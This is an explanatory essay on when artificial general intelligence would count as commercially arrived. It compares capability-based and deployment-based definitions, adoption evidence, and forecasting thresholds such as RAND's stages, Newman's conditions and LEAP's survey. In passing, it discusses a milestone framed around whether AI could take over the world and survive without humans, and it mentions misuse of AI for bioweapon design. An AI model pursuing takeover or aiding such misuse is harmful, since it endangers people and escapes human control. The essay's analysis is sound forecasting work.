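# When AGI would count as commercially arrived: user shares, deployment scale and other thresholds

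## From a working system to a widely used one

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of cognitive work. Forecasts of when it will arrive differ by decades, partly because forecasters disagree about the pace of research and partly because "arrive" can mean several things. A system may work inside the company that built it for months before anyone else can buy it. It may then be on sale for years before most people use it, and any effect on wages or growth may take longer still.

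On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived." In the full post, which Kanchwala reproduces in *'AGI Has Arrived'*, Huang also congratulated OpenAI and said that more than 100,000 Nvidia processors were behind Astra, with 400,000 more on their way. He did not say what he meant by AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of such claims, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

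Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial motive, and he clearly did. Nvidia sells AI chips, and it had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). That is a reason to discount the announcement, though it does not make it false. The more serious problem is that Huang did not define AGI, so nobody can check his claim. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had been no more exact when he said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by an association of researchers in the field, found no definition, test or threshold in either man's statement. Marcus does have a test, which he drew up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. It has ten tasks, and they would consider success at eight of them strong evidence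 of generality.

Six months earlier, in March, Huang had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a $1 billion company (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that until somebody sees one "it's a hypothetical." Huang's definition could therefore be dated from when a model becomes able to build the company or from when the company exists, with customers and a valuation, which could be years later.

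By 6 September, Astra was a working system that outsiders had tested. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, scored it at 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software around the model and 99.9 percent with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests, but declined to call this AGI. Astra was also starting to reach some paying customers. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, from 9 September, describes a release still in progress to OpenAI's premium and business subscribers, with no announced plan for people on free accounts. Wide use was a separate matter that neither Huang nor Marcus had raised.

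### What the term covers

The best-known definition of AGI, from the Charter that OpenAI published in 2018, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Hanna and Bender (2025) quote it in *The Myth of AGI*, where they criticize AGI as a vague label that companies shape to suit their own finances. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (roughly, "When has AGI really come?"), finds three conditions in the definition: a system must do a broad range of work, do it better than people, and be highly autonomous. The definition does not require consciousness or emotion. Other researchers instead define AGI by cognitive tests of whether a system has the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult in abilities such as reasoning, memory and perception.

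The choice of definition can shift the date of AGI's arrival by years, even without considering how many people use it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts their view with that of Joscha Bach, another early advocate of the field, who holds that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. By Bach's standard, the models of September 2026 still fell short. Both views are about what machines can do, and the range of possible dates widens further if the definition also depends on who uses them.

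### Three stages and a fourth

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), separates these dates by dividing the process into three stages. Capability existence comes when a system first has a given capability, most likely inside the company that developed it. At operational deployment, people have built the capability into widely used products or workflows, but it has not yet had broad effects on society. The onset of societal transformation comes when AI measurably affects productivity, labor markets, national security or relations between states at a significant scale. How to measure these effects is also disputed. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that he would look to real interest rates, which by his rule of thumb should rise about one percentage point for every extra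 point of growth.

Commercial availability, the point at which customers outside the developer can buy and use a system, falls between the first and second stages. It matters for a commercial definition of arrival, but the RAND scheme has no separate name for it. Sarma and colleagues do note that legal, regulatory or strategic constraints may keep a system inside its developer for some time. In the same week as Huang's post, OpenAI provided an example of a capability that existed before it was for sale. It disclosed a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the AGI Society, an internal model more capable than Astra, the model on sale, had produced the proof. Astra then formalized and verified the result.

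Distinguishing the four points resolves some apparent disagreements over forecasts. Computer scientists usually predict when a capability will exist, while economists usually predict when it will change the economy. Sarma and colleagues imagine a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labor until 2045, and both could be right. Other disagreements remain, since the same report finds that people with similar training and identical data still reach very different conclusions.

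How long the gaps last is harder to say, and the RAND report needs careful reading on this point. Language models did the primary drafting, with RAND's researchers directing and checking, and two of the report's examples measure different intervals. American factories saw large productivity gains from electricity decades after they first adopted it, a lag between adoption and economic effect. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launch, by one analyst's estimate, but that figure covers only the time from availability to use. It is presented as a limit on the electricity comparison, yet a chatbot could gain users in weeks and still take decades to alter productivity. The report's other reason to expect shorter gaps is that capable AI might help with its own deployment, which is plausible but so far mostly conjecture.

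The consultancy Forrester also took Astra as the arrival of AGI, though of a "barely competent" kind, and placed it at the first of four levels: competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent. Forrester defines all four by what the software can do rather than how widely it is used, so a model could reach the top level with no customers.

### In the lab or in the field

In 2023, the software engineer Steve Newman asked which part of the process forecasters have in mind, in Second Thoughts' *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab*. He argues that AGI will be as hard to date as the rise of online shopping, unlike the nuclear age, which began with the first test explosion at 5:29 a.m. on 16 July 1945. According to 吴, the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy goes further and thinks AGI may blend so smoothly into existing growth that nobody will find the turning point even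 afterwards. Newman was responding to a paper that forecast when human-level robots would be on the market in mass quantities for less than $25 an hour. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* put the probability so low largely because it set that threshold. Someone who expected a single disembodied intelligence filling a data center by 2043 could accept every number in the paper without changing their own forecast.

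Newman's answer is a list of ten conditions, each of which a system may meet at its own pace.

Newman works out numbers only for cost. Most workers earn between a few dollars and a few hundred dollars an hour, so a human-level system that cost $1,000 an hour to run would see little use outside laboratories, while one that cost $1 would transform the economy. At 2023 rates, chips gave about 27 percent more computation per dollar each year, and algorithms doubled in efficiency every nine months. Over two years, chips contribute a factor of 1.27² ≈ 1.6 and algorithms 2^(24/9) ≈ 6.3, so costs fall about tenfold. At that pace, a system that starts at $1,000 an hour would cost $100 after two years and undercut some lawyers. After four years it would cost $10 and undercut most workers in rich countries, and after six it would reach $1. If costs fell tenfold every year instead, this would take three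 years. Newman also warns that the first working system might cost far more than $1,000 an hour, which would lengthen the wait.

He calls the next step availability, meaning whether enough processors exist to run a thousand, a million or a billion copies. This differs from commercial availability, because a company can put a system on sale and still be unable to serve most of the people who want it. Chip factories take years to expand, partly because they depend on machines that a single firm, ASML, builds in small numbers.

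Several conditions concern the work itself. Quality is whether the system performs like a mediocre person, a specialist or the best in the world. Chess programs took about thirty years to go from passable amateur to champion. Speed is how long the system takes to do a task. Independence is whether it can run without supervision. Newman's example is the self-driving car, where the last one percent of the job has taken many years, though he says that in other fields a system that handles 99 percent can already be economically useful if it fails gracefully. Training status is whether the system comes ready for a particular job, like an experienced worker, or has to learn it first.

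A system might pass on all of these and still disappoint in a real workplace. Newman illustrates real-world applicability with radiology. Eleven years after the 2012 leap in image recognition, the job market for radiologists had hardly changed, partly because much of the work is talking to other doctors and partly because each hospital keeps its data in its own way. He thinks a true AGI might bridge such gaps itself, as a new employee does, but would probably still need some time on the job. He calls reliability a wild card, and groups it with safety, security and alignment (whether the system keeps to its intended purpose). OpenAI spent six months on this for GPT-4, and users still found ways around the safeguards. Physicality covers whether robot bodies exist, and whether they can manage surgery or a construction site in addition to simple tasks in a controlled room.

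The last condition is adoption. Even a cheap, reliable and useful system may go unused because of regulators, cautious managers, customers' tastes or political pressure. Newman notes that many industries still relied on fax machines in 2023, and he wonders how quickly a business that has not switched from fax to email would replace people with AI.

Not every purpose requires all ten conditions, which is why he thinks a single date for AGI is of little use. For example, a few expert-level systems in one laboratory might be enough for someone to design a biological weapon, provided the systems understood the practical side of synthesis and distribution as well as the genetics. Price hardly matters in this case, because ten copies running day and night for a month at $1,000 an hour each would cost about $7 million, which a government or a rich group could pay. Adoption matters even less. The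 relevant date is therefore close to the first stage, capability existence, and may fall before any product launch. Sarma and colleagues add that it may fall before AGI itself, since a system that is far from general could still be dangerous in biology or cybersecurity.

At the other end, Newman estimates that large changes in the labor market would take many millions of copies, probably with bodies. A million copies, each working 2,000 hours a year, would cost $2 trillion annually at $1,000 an hour and $2 billion at $1 an hour. So the same machine could be an urgent matter for a weapons inspector before it matters to a labor ministry. The need for bodies is the weaker part of the estimate, since much paid work happens at a screen and could change without robots. Newman puts the point at which AI starts to speed up its own development between these two cases. That point depends on whether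 it would take thousands or millions of virtual researchers, and on how talented they would have to be.

The RAND report draws a similar distinction for policy: safety and security measures should follow what systems can do, while labor and education policy can wait for signs in the economy, which leaves more time to observe and adjust. Confusing the two matters because, in crisis exercises RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

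### The missing number

No widely used definition of AGI sets a share of users. Sarma and colleagues collect eight definitions, seven of which describe abilities: performing most economically valuable work, practicing most human professions, matching top experts, equaling an educated adult's cognition, pursuing goals independently, automating AI research, and automating science in general. The eighth, transformative AI, depends on effects in the world, and forecasters often define it as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labor. That fraction, like the "most" in OpenAI's Charter, is a share of work, and a firm with few employees could automate a lot of work. The profit figure that reporters found in the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI is in dollars, not users.

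The accounts of deployment come closest to specifying a user share. RAND's second stage requires "widely used products or workflows", and under adoption, Newman asks whether the system is "in fact being widely used". Neither gives a number for "widely" or says whether to count people, firms or hours of work.

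## Whether deployment belongs in the definition of AGI

A system that could do most desk work would count as AGI under most published definitions, even if nobody used it. Some writers prefer a milestone that includes deployment, and others think cases like this one show that the label "AGI" isn't very useful.

### Potential without deployment

The fullest argument for leaving deployment out comes from Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, the paper that introduced Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI". The team went through nine earlier accounts of AGI and drew up six principles, the fourth of which is "Focus on Potential, not Deployment." Spelled out, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

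1. AGI is a matter of what a system can do, across how many tasks and how well.
2. A system may be able to do a task that nobody lets it do. Law, social attitudes, ethical objections and worries about safety can all keep a capable system out of use.
3. These obstacles belong to the society around the system, and they can appear or vanish while the system stays exactly the same.
4. Therefore, a definition that required deployment could give opposite verdicts on identical systems, and it should be enough to demonstrate that a system can perform the tasks.

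Morris and colleagues state the first two premises outright. They only imply the third, by calling the obstacles "non-technical hurdles".

"Levels of AGI" notes that defining AGI as a system that has replaced a certain share of workers requires deployment, while defining it as a system capable of replacing them requires only a demonstration. The paper criticizes the definition in OpenAI's Charter on this ground, since a system produces economic value only when somebody uses it. That criticism seems a little harsh, because the Charter's definition requires systems to outperform people and does not mention adoption. A system could meet it by outperforming people in a trial where both did the same jobs.

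The argument depends mostly on its first premise, and whether to accept that premise depends on what the term is for. Morris and colleagues want to compare models, assess risks and measure progress, and it would be odd to wait for customers before doing so. A safety assessment in particular should come before release. If deployment were part of the test, a developer would have to release a system to find out whether it needed assessing. A finance ministry worried about income tax has less reason to accept the premise, because a system that nobody uses does not put taxpayers out of work.

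The principle also allows some contact with real work. Morris and colleagues want test tasks to resemble things people value, even if such tasks are harder to automate and score. One of the nine accounts they discuss is a test from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who would give an AI $100,000 and see whether it could make $1 million within several months. They think this roughly matches their "Competent AGI" level, at which a system does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Suleyman's test would require real money and real customers, so the "deployment" that they exclude must be something like general use, not a field trial of a single system. Much of the later dispute is about how far field trials can go.

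Google researchers returned to the subject in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which presents the 2023 levels as a first step and proposes a framework based on cognition. They worry that people will keep both underestimating and overhyping AI systems until someone measures them properly.

The largest survey of AI researchers also left deployment out. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading conferences and journals. It defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and added, "Think feasibility, not adoption." The same sentence appears in the question about full automation of labor, which asks about occupations instead of tasks. Both questions also exclude work where being human is itself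 an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

For individual tasks, such as folding laundry, the survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could, in less than a year, get a machine to do it. It told respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to, so the system need not exist yet. Morris and colleagues set a stricter standard by asking for a demonstration, but neither standard requires adoption.

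People may count adoption even when told to ignore it. Respondents forecast full automation of labor more than sixty years after HLMI, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that respondents may have taken the question about occupations to require adoption, contrary to its wording. The gap could also have other causes, since the two questions were introduced differently and only one made respondents think through particular jobs first. But if specialists did confuse ability with use despite the instruction, newspaper readers are unlikely to do better.

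### What use reveals

The case for counting deployment starts with the weakness of tests. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, his regular co-author Sayash Kapoor and others propose measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged. Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 95 percent of the time, which would look good on a benchmark. If the job has twenty steps and the errors are independent, the agent will finish without a mistake only about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). If nobody can tell in advance which steps will go wrong, someone has to check every step.

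Other failures come from the workplace itself. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), podcast host Dwarkesh Patel describes a dinner where a biologist said that her work lately involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel disagreed, arguing that it isn't worth building a separate training pipeline for each lab's way of preparing slides and for every other small task, and that human workers are valuable because they learn such tasks on the job. A model might therefore pass a test of cell recognition and still be of little help in the biologist's lab.

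Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers without hesitation. But this was itself a test, although a long and messy one with human judges, and it revealed the weakness without anyone putting the agents on sale. The result therefore supports better tests at least as much as it supports including deployment in the definition.

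The other argument for including deployment is that outsiders can observe use. They can count subscriptions, invoices and hours at work, whereas they often have to take a laboratory's results on trust. But these counts may not measure general intelligence. Millions of people use search engines and spreadsheets every day, and nobody concludes that these are generally intelligent. Wide use of an AI system shows that it is good enough for some tasks at its price, but one would still have to find out which tasks those are.

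One proposal deliberately makes deployment part of the milestone. In January 2026, a post in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra edits, suggested that forecasters replace AGI with "a completely self-sufficient AI population". This means a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots that sustain them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to repair the grid, mine quartz, etch wafers, build new data centers and eventually invent new technologies as the old materials ran out.

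Capability alone would not be enough. AIs might be able to run power stations while people still built and maintained them. If those people died, there might be too few robots to keep the grid running, and the AIs might fail to build more in time. The author calls this dependence on deployment "a feature rather than a bug". Once AIs can handle every part of their own production, the author expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to let them, because it would be faster and cheaper. Anyone who expects a long delay then has an important disagreement with the author, which a good forecasting target should reveal.

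The author doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. The industry faces few consumer regulations and already automates as much of its own research as it can. An AI company could also buy or build a slower part of the supply chain. This is plausible for research and chip design, but less so for mines and power stations, which need permits and take years to build. The author also treats the length of the delay as an open question.

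Even so, the milestone is a poor model for commercial arrival. A self-sufficient AI population needs deep deployment in one chain of industries and no consumers, so it could exist in a country where hospitals, schools and law firms barely used AI. The author also concedes that there may be an ambiguous period in which a few people still do odd jobs along the chain and nobody knows how replaceable they are, and that the only decisive test would be to remove them. The milestone suits the author's purpose of forecasting whether AI could take over the world, because AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would not survive either. The author thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

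### Slow uptake as evidence

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel defines AGI by ability, as a system that could completely automate, say, 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs. But he thinks adoption in the market is how to tell whether a system has that ability. When AI companies blame disappointing use outside programming on the time new technology takes to spread, Patel calls this "cope", slang for a comforting excuse.

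Patel notes that companies hire people all the time, although hiring is expensive and risky because it is hard to tell good candidates from bad ones. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes, whom he cites, points out that skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into a new economy almost at once. An AI with human abilities should be even easier to hire. It could read a firm's entire message archive in minutes and share what it learned with its copies, and a manager who was happy with one copy could order more. Patel argues that firms would spend trillions of dollars a year on such workers if they existed. The AI companies earned far less than that, so their models must have lacked something that human workers have.

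He put the shortfall at four orders of magnitude, which looks too large. In a later interview he said total human wages were more than $50 trillion a year, and one ten-thousandth of $50 trillion is $5 billion. Anthropic's revenue alone grew from $1 billion to between $9 billion and $10 billion during 2025, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The AI companies would still need to explain even a thousandfold gap.

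Patel put the argument to Amodei in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei answered that diffusion is "very real", though he expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which a developer can set up with almost no effort. Individual enthusiasts and young startups adopt such a product many months before a large food company does, because the company has to get it past its lawyers, meet security and compliance rules, and set it up for all its staff.

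Amodei has an obvious interest in blaming slow sales on customers' paperwork. Still, his example is a good one because every customer is offered the same product. If a startup adopts it in January and a food company in September, missing ability is unlikely to explain the difference. Patel's inference is therefore too strong as a general rule. But the delay in the example lasts only months, and it would have to be much longer to explain a gap of three orders of magnitude.

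Regulation is a bigger problem for Patel's argument. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on legal advice from AI, and public resistance to self-driving cars that they judge safer than human drivers. In such fields, we can learn little about the technology from a low share of use. Patel's comparison with immigrants works against him here, because even a skilled foreign surgeon usually has to satisfy a licensing board before operating, and no board will yet examine a language model.

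Liability has a similar effect. If an employee gives a client ruinous advice, the client knows whom to sue, and a professional body may bar the employee from practising. If an AI gives the advice, the firm may have to bear the whole loss or argue with the supplier over who is liable. A cautious firm might reasonably keep a person in the job even if the AI made fewer mistakes. Insurance could solve this in time, but insurers will want some years of claims data before they set premiums.

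The need to reorganize work is a weaker objection to Patel than it appears. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, from May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor list what must happen before AI changes an economy: companies must develop useful products, train their staff and change how they are organized, while laws and norms catch up. This took decades with electricity, computing and the internet. Patel can reply that people had to rebuild their workplaces around those technologies because they were tools, whereas an AI as capable as a person should adapt to the workplace, as a new colleague does. Narayanan and Kapoor are extremely skeptical that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" for workers. But their doubt is about the agents themselves, so if they are right, Patel would say that the agents are not yet AGI.

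Patel's argument is best applied one field at a time. Where employers are free to choose, mistakes do little harm and nobody needs a license, slow uptake over several years is decent evidence that a system cannot really do the job. It is much weaker evidence in medicine, law or transport. Households are hard to classify. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) writes that he found it easy not to think about AI during a few weeks away for his wedding. He gives two reasons: society resists change more than in earlier eras, and AI has brought most people few new physical goods. The first reason counts against Patel's argument, but the second is roughly what Patel would predict.

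Patel (2026) gives a sharper, more recent example in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. He writes that by November 2026 GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the hardest in mathematics, "but it can't be my video editor". He still thinks a weak ability to learn holds models back, but he expects superintelligence by 2030 because he believes AI research is one of the fields where progress is easy to measure and therefore to automate. So someone can treat slow adoption as a sign that models lack an ability today and still expect them to gain it soon.

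### A verdict only in hindsight

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Morris and colleagues that deployment depends on society, but they draw a different conclusion. In AI Snake Oil they sort definitions of AGI into those based on a system's impact on the world, its inner workings and its behavior in controlled settings, and they find all three kinds inadequate. Definitions based on behavior are the most common. In practice they rely on benchmarks, so companies have an incentive to build systems that beat the benchmarks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a much more competent version of OpenAI's o3, which could search the web and run code. If asked to play chess, it would download a chess program and beat anyone. They think such a system might well satisfy some definitions of AGI and still fail badly at many real tasks.

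They care about impact, so they have some sympathy for the Charter's definition, since AI that met it would undoubtedly matter. But in their view, whether AI meets it is a fact about the state of the world, and it would be a category error to test a system alone in a laboratory to see whether it outperforms people at their jobs. Medical research, for example, includes running large experiments on human subjects, which society should not and will not let AI do on its own authority. AI therefore cannot do the whole job of a medical researcher, however able it is. Morris and colleagues would take the same example as a reason to ignore permission and look only at ability.

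Narayanan and Kapoor add that even a system's ability would remain uncertain, because nobody can simulate a working economy well enough to test it. People will find out what the system can do only by using it, sector by sector. An impact-based definition can therefore be applied only in retrospect, and they conclude that a company's announcement of AGI gives businesses and governments nothing to act on.

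This goes too far in one respect, because limited trials can reduce the uncertainty long before AI has spread through the economy. A hospital can try a system on a thousand cases, and an insurer can give it one department for a year, though neither trial would settle what the system could do everywhere. Relying on hindsight is also less damaging to a notion of commercial arrival than to a definition of AGI, because someone who asks when AGI became a normal part of business is already asking about the state of the world. Economists routinely date recessions months after they begin, and the delay doesn't make the recessions less real.

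The position has shifted a little since 2025. In a keynote published in July, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously, but still maintains that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organization to study the bottlenecks between what AI can do and what it changes. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and the speed of human and organizational change to determine how soon AI's effects follow.

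In the November essay, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are also more impatient with the bottlenecks. They think discussion of AI drug discovery should start with whether clinical trials could be made faster and more efficient, whereas skeptics often go no further than noting that trials will still take years. On this view, governments help decide when AI has its effects, so two countries with the same models could see AGI arrive at quite different times, if "arrive" refers to impact. Narayanan and Kapoor had already suggested this in 2025, when they judged that Chinese models were at most a year behind American ones but that China was well behind in digitization, cloud computing and worker training, all of which affect how fast AI spreads.

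A more formal comparison of definitions also finds the economic ones hard to apply in advance. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, uses five families of definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the family based on task performance could certify the claim. The families based on a ladder of capabilities, on psychometric tests and on how efficiently a system learns new skills did not certify it. The economic family was "indeterminate without labor-substitution evidence", meaning that somebody would first have to show that AI was in fact replacing labor. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, and describes the exercise as a demonstration that others still need to check.

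### A year to adjust

Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could transform the economy, offers a compromise. He counts a task as within AI's reach if AI could "readily" take it over, meaning after about a year of adjustment. AI does not have to be doing the task already, but a task that it could do in principle does not count if firms would need a decade to make that possible.

The survey's definition of a feasible task also has a one-year limit, but that year is for a leading lab to get the machine working, whereas Davidson's is for users to do things like engineering and reorganizing work. This makes his standard much closer to commercial use. Electric motors would have met a feasibility standard decades before they met Davidson's, because American factories took so long to gain much from them. Claude Code would easily meet Davidson's standard if large companies need only some months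 more than startups to make use of it.

The weakness is that somebody has to judge what organizations could do in a year if they tried. That is fairly easy for a programming tool. For a hospital, it depends on whether "adjustment" includes persuading a regulator. If it does, the definition again depends on law, and Morris and colleagues' objection applies. If it doesn't, a system could count as readily able to do work that it won't be legally allowed to do for twenty years. Including regulatory approval suits someone forecasting wages, while leaving it out suits someone comparing models.

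### A system that nobody may buy

Suppose a developer tests a new system with no robot body in a hundred volunteer offices for a year. It does every job there, from payroll to the chief executive's, as well as experienced staff do and at a lower cost. The government then bans its sale, and the developer switches it off in every office. Is the system AGI?

| Position | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
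| Morris and colleagues | Yes | The trial showed the ability, and the ban is a non-technical hurdle. |
| Grace and colleagues, on HLMI | No | "Every task" includes wiring a house. The ban makes no difference. |
| Patel, in Dwarkesh Podcast | Yes | The system could automate knowledge work, and the ban explains the missing revenue. |
| Davidson | Yes for office work, on one reading | Offices could adjust within a year, unless the year must also cover changing the law. |
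| Planned Obsolescence | Milestone not reached | Without people, nobody would maintain the power stations or make the chips. |
| Aguilera Briones, on economic definitions | Undecided | The ban prevents any lasting evidence that the system replaces labor. |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, in AI Snake Oil | No useful answer yet | A hundred volunteers are not an economy, and the effects depend on what society does next. |

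The two negative verdicts come from the system's lack of a body, not from the ban, and would be the same if every office in the world had bought it. Patel's verdict shows the limits of his argument, since this system has every ability he asks for but no sales. He could fairly answer that no such ban was in force when he wrote, so low revenue needed another explanation.

Now suppose that the government lifts the ban after ten years and most offices buy the system within two. A definition based on ability dates the arrival of AGI to the trial. One that requires wide use dates it about twelve years later, although the software is the same. If a new government restored the ban, the second definition would imply that AGI had ceased to exist, which is absurd, because it would only have left the market.

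This is a good reason to keep deployment out of the definition of AGI and to treat commercial arrival as a separate event with its own test. But the critics are right that deployment provides necessary evidence. Without the year of use in a hundred offices, the claim that the system could do every office job would rest on the developer's benchmarks, and the dispute over whether it was AGI would begin again.

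## Commercial availability: who can buy it, and at what price

The simplest test of commercial arrival is whether anyone outside the developer can buy a system that is good enough. Whoever applies this test doesn't need to count users, but must decide how good the system has to be, how much it may cost and who must be able to buy it.

One of the more exact attempts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), through which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI scientists, executives, economists and successful forecasters every month. In the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions. In outline, the conditions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) are:

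1. The system can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. It has to do so on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and the comparison is with how well people performed in 2025.
2. Running the system costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

### What each clause excludes

"Commercially available" rules out a system that works only inside its developer or in a government laboratory. However capable it was, the internal model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof would not have counted until OpenAI sold access to it. The clause sets no minimum number of customers.

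The word "every" is probably the hardest part to satisfy. A system that beat the 90th-percentile professional in 199 of 200 desk occupations would fail. The survey by Grace and colleagues excluded work where being human is itself an advantage, but LEAP's published wording has no such exception. Read literally, it requires a system to outdo nine in ten psychotherapists, even with clients who would rather talk to a person. The definition covers only non-physical work, which leaves out electricians and most nurses, so a system could meet it without robotics.

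The 90 percent is a share of tasks, not of hours. Suppose an accountant's job consists of twenty tasks and the system fails at two of them, negotiating with tax inspectors and calming anxious clients. It would still meet the threshold, though those two tasks might fill half the accountant's week and be the main reason clients pay. AGI could be on sale by this definition while accounting firms still needed many accountants.

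Fixing the human standard at 2025 keeps it constant. Lawyers in 2035 will presumably use AI themselves, so a machine compared with them would partly be compared with other machines. But testers in 2035 cannot hire a lawyer from 2025, so they would have to rely on old case files or on their own judgment of how good lawyers used to be.

This is part of the reason for LEAP's last requirement, a vote. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that a system meeting the two conditions exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this agreement, rather than the year in which a system would first meet the conditions. The median expert's answer was 2050. No existing test covers every desk job, and it is hard to see who would pay for one. The institute can at least count votes, and use the result to reward accurate forecasters. *The Longitudinal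 Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the panel had 339 experts, so among the experts alone 170 would have to agree. The panel also includes "superforecasters", most of whom earned the title by finishing in the top 2 percent for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

The vote means that LEAP's dates are partly forecasts of opinion. If a system met both conditions in 2038 but only 45 percent of the panel accepted this until 2040, AGI would date from 2040. A panelist who expects the others to be slow to agree should therefore give a later date than the one when they think the conditions will be met. The institute itself once overlooked this kind of distinction when reporting results. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected that an earlier report gave a plain probability for an outcome when panelists had answered a different question.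 The institute reworded the passage to say that the average expert thought 23 percent of panelists would judge the world of 2030 closest to a "rapid" scenario for AI progress. In wave 8 the institute instead asked for the probability that a majority will agree.

A footnote to the wave 8 post gives another version of the definition, the first year in which a commercial system beats "top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. This is stricter about quality, since a system better than 95 percent of lawyers would still fall short of the best one. It is looser in other respects, because it has no price limit and doesn't require success in every occupation. A system that beat the world's best at nearly all office work but was poor at translation would pass the footnote's test and fail the main text's. The main text's version is presumably the one to rely on, since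 the post gives it as the wording of the question.

### Two other rules

Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making organization, offered $225,000 in prizes for essays on AI, including on the probability that someone would develop AGI by 1 January 2043. In a note, it defined AGI as "something like" AI that can "quickly and affordably" learn nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks and perform them "at roughly human cost or less."

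Under this wording AGI only has to be developed, so a system that never went on sale could qualify. In most other ways the contest was more demanding than LEAP. It did not exclude physical work, so one entrant, whose estimate was below 1 percent, required cheap robots. It also covered the cost of training, whereas LEAP's limit applies only to inference, which is running a model that is already trained. If a system needed a $10 million training run to learn a rare occupation, an employer of fifty archivists would not pay for it, even if each hour of use were cheap. Open Philanthropy admitted that AGI is "notoriously thorny" to define and said its real interest was the existential threat from advanced AI. A loose definition does little harm for that purpose, but it is too imprecise to settle a bet on whether AGI has arrived.

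Manifold is a prediction market that runs on play money. Under its question *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, AGI arrives on the first date when a system that scores above 95 percent on a particular test is "accessible to customers external to the AI developer."

The test comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). It covers ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the basis for most clinical intelligence tests: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth 10 percent, and a total of 100 percent means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero for storing long-term memories, which includes tasks such as recalling the gist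 of a story after a delay.

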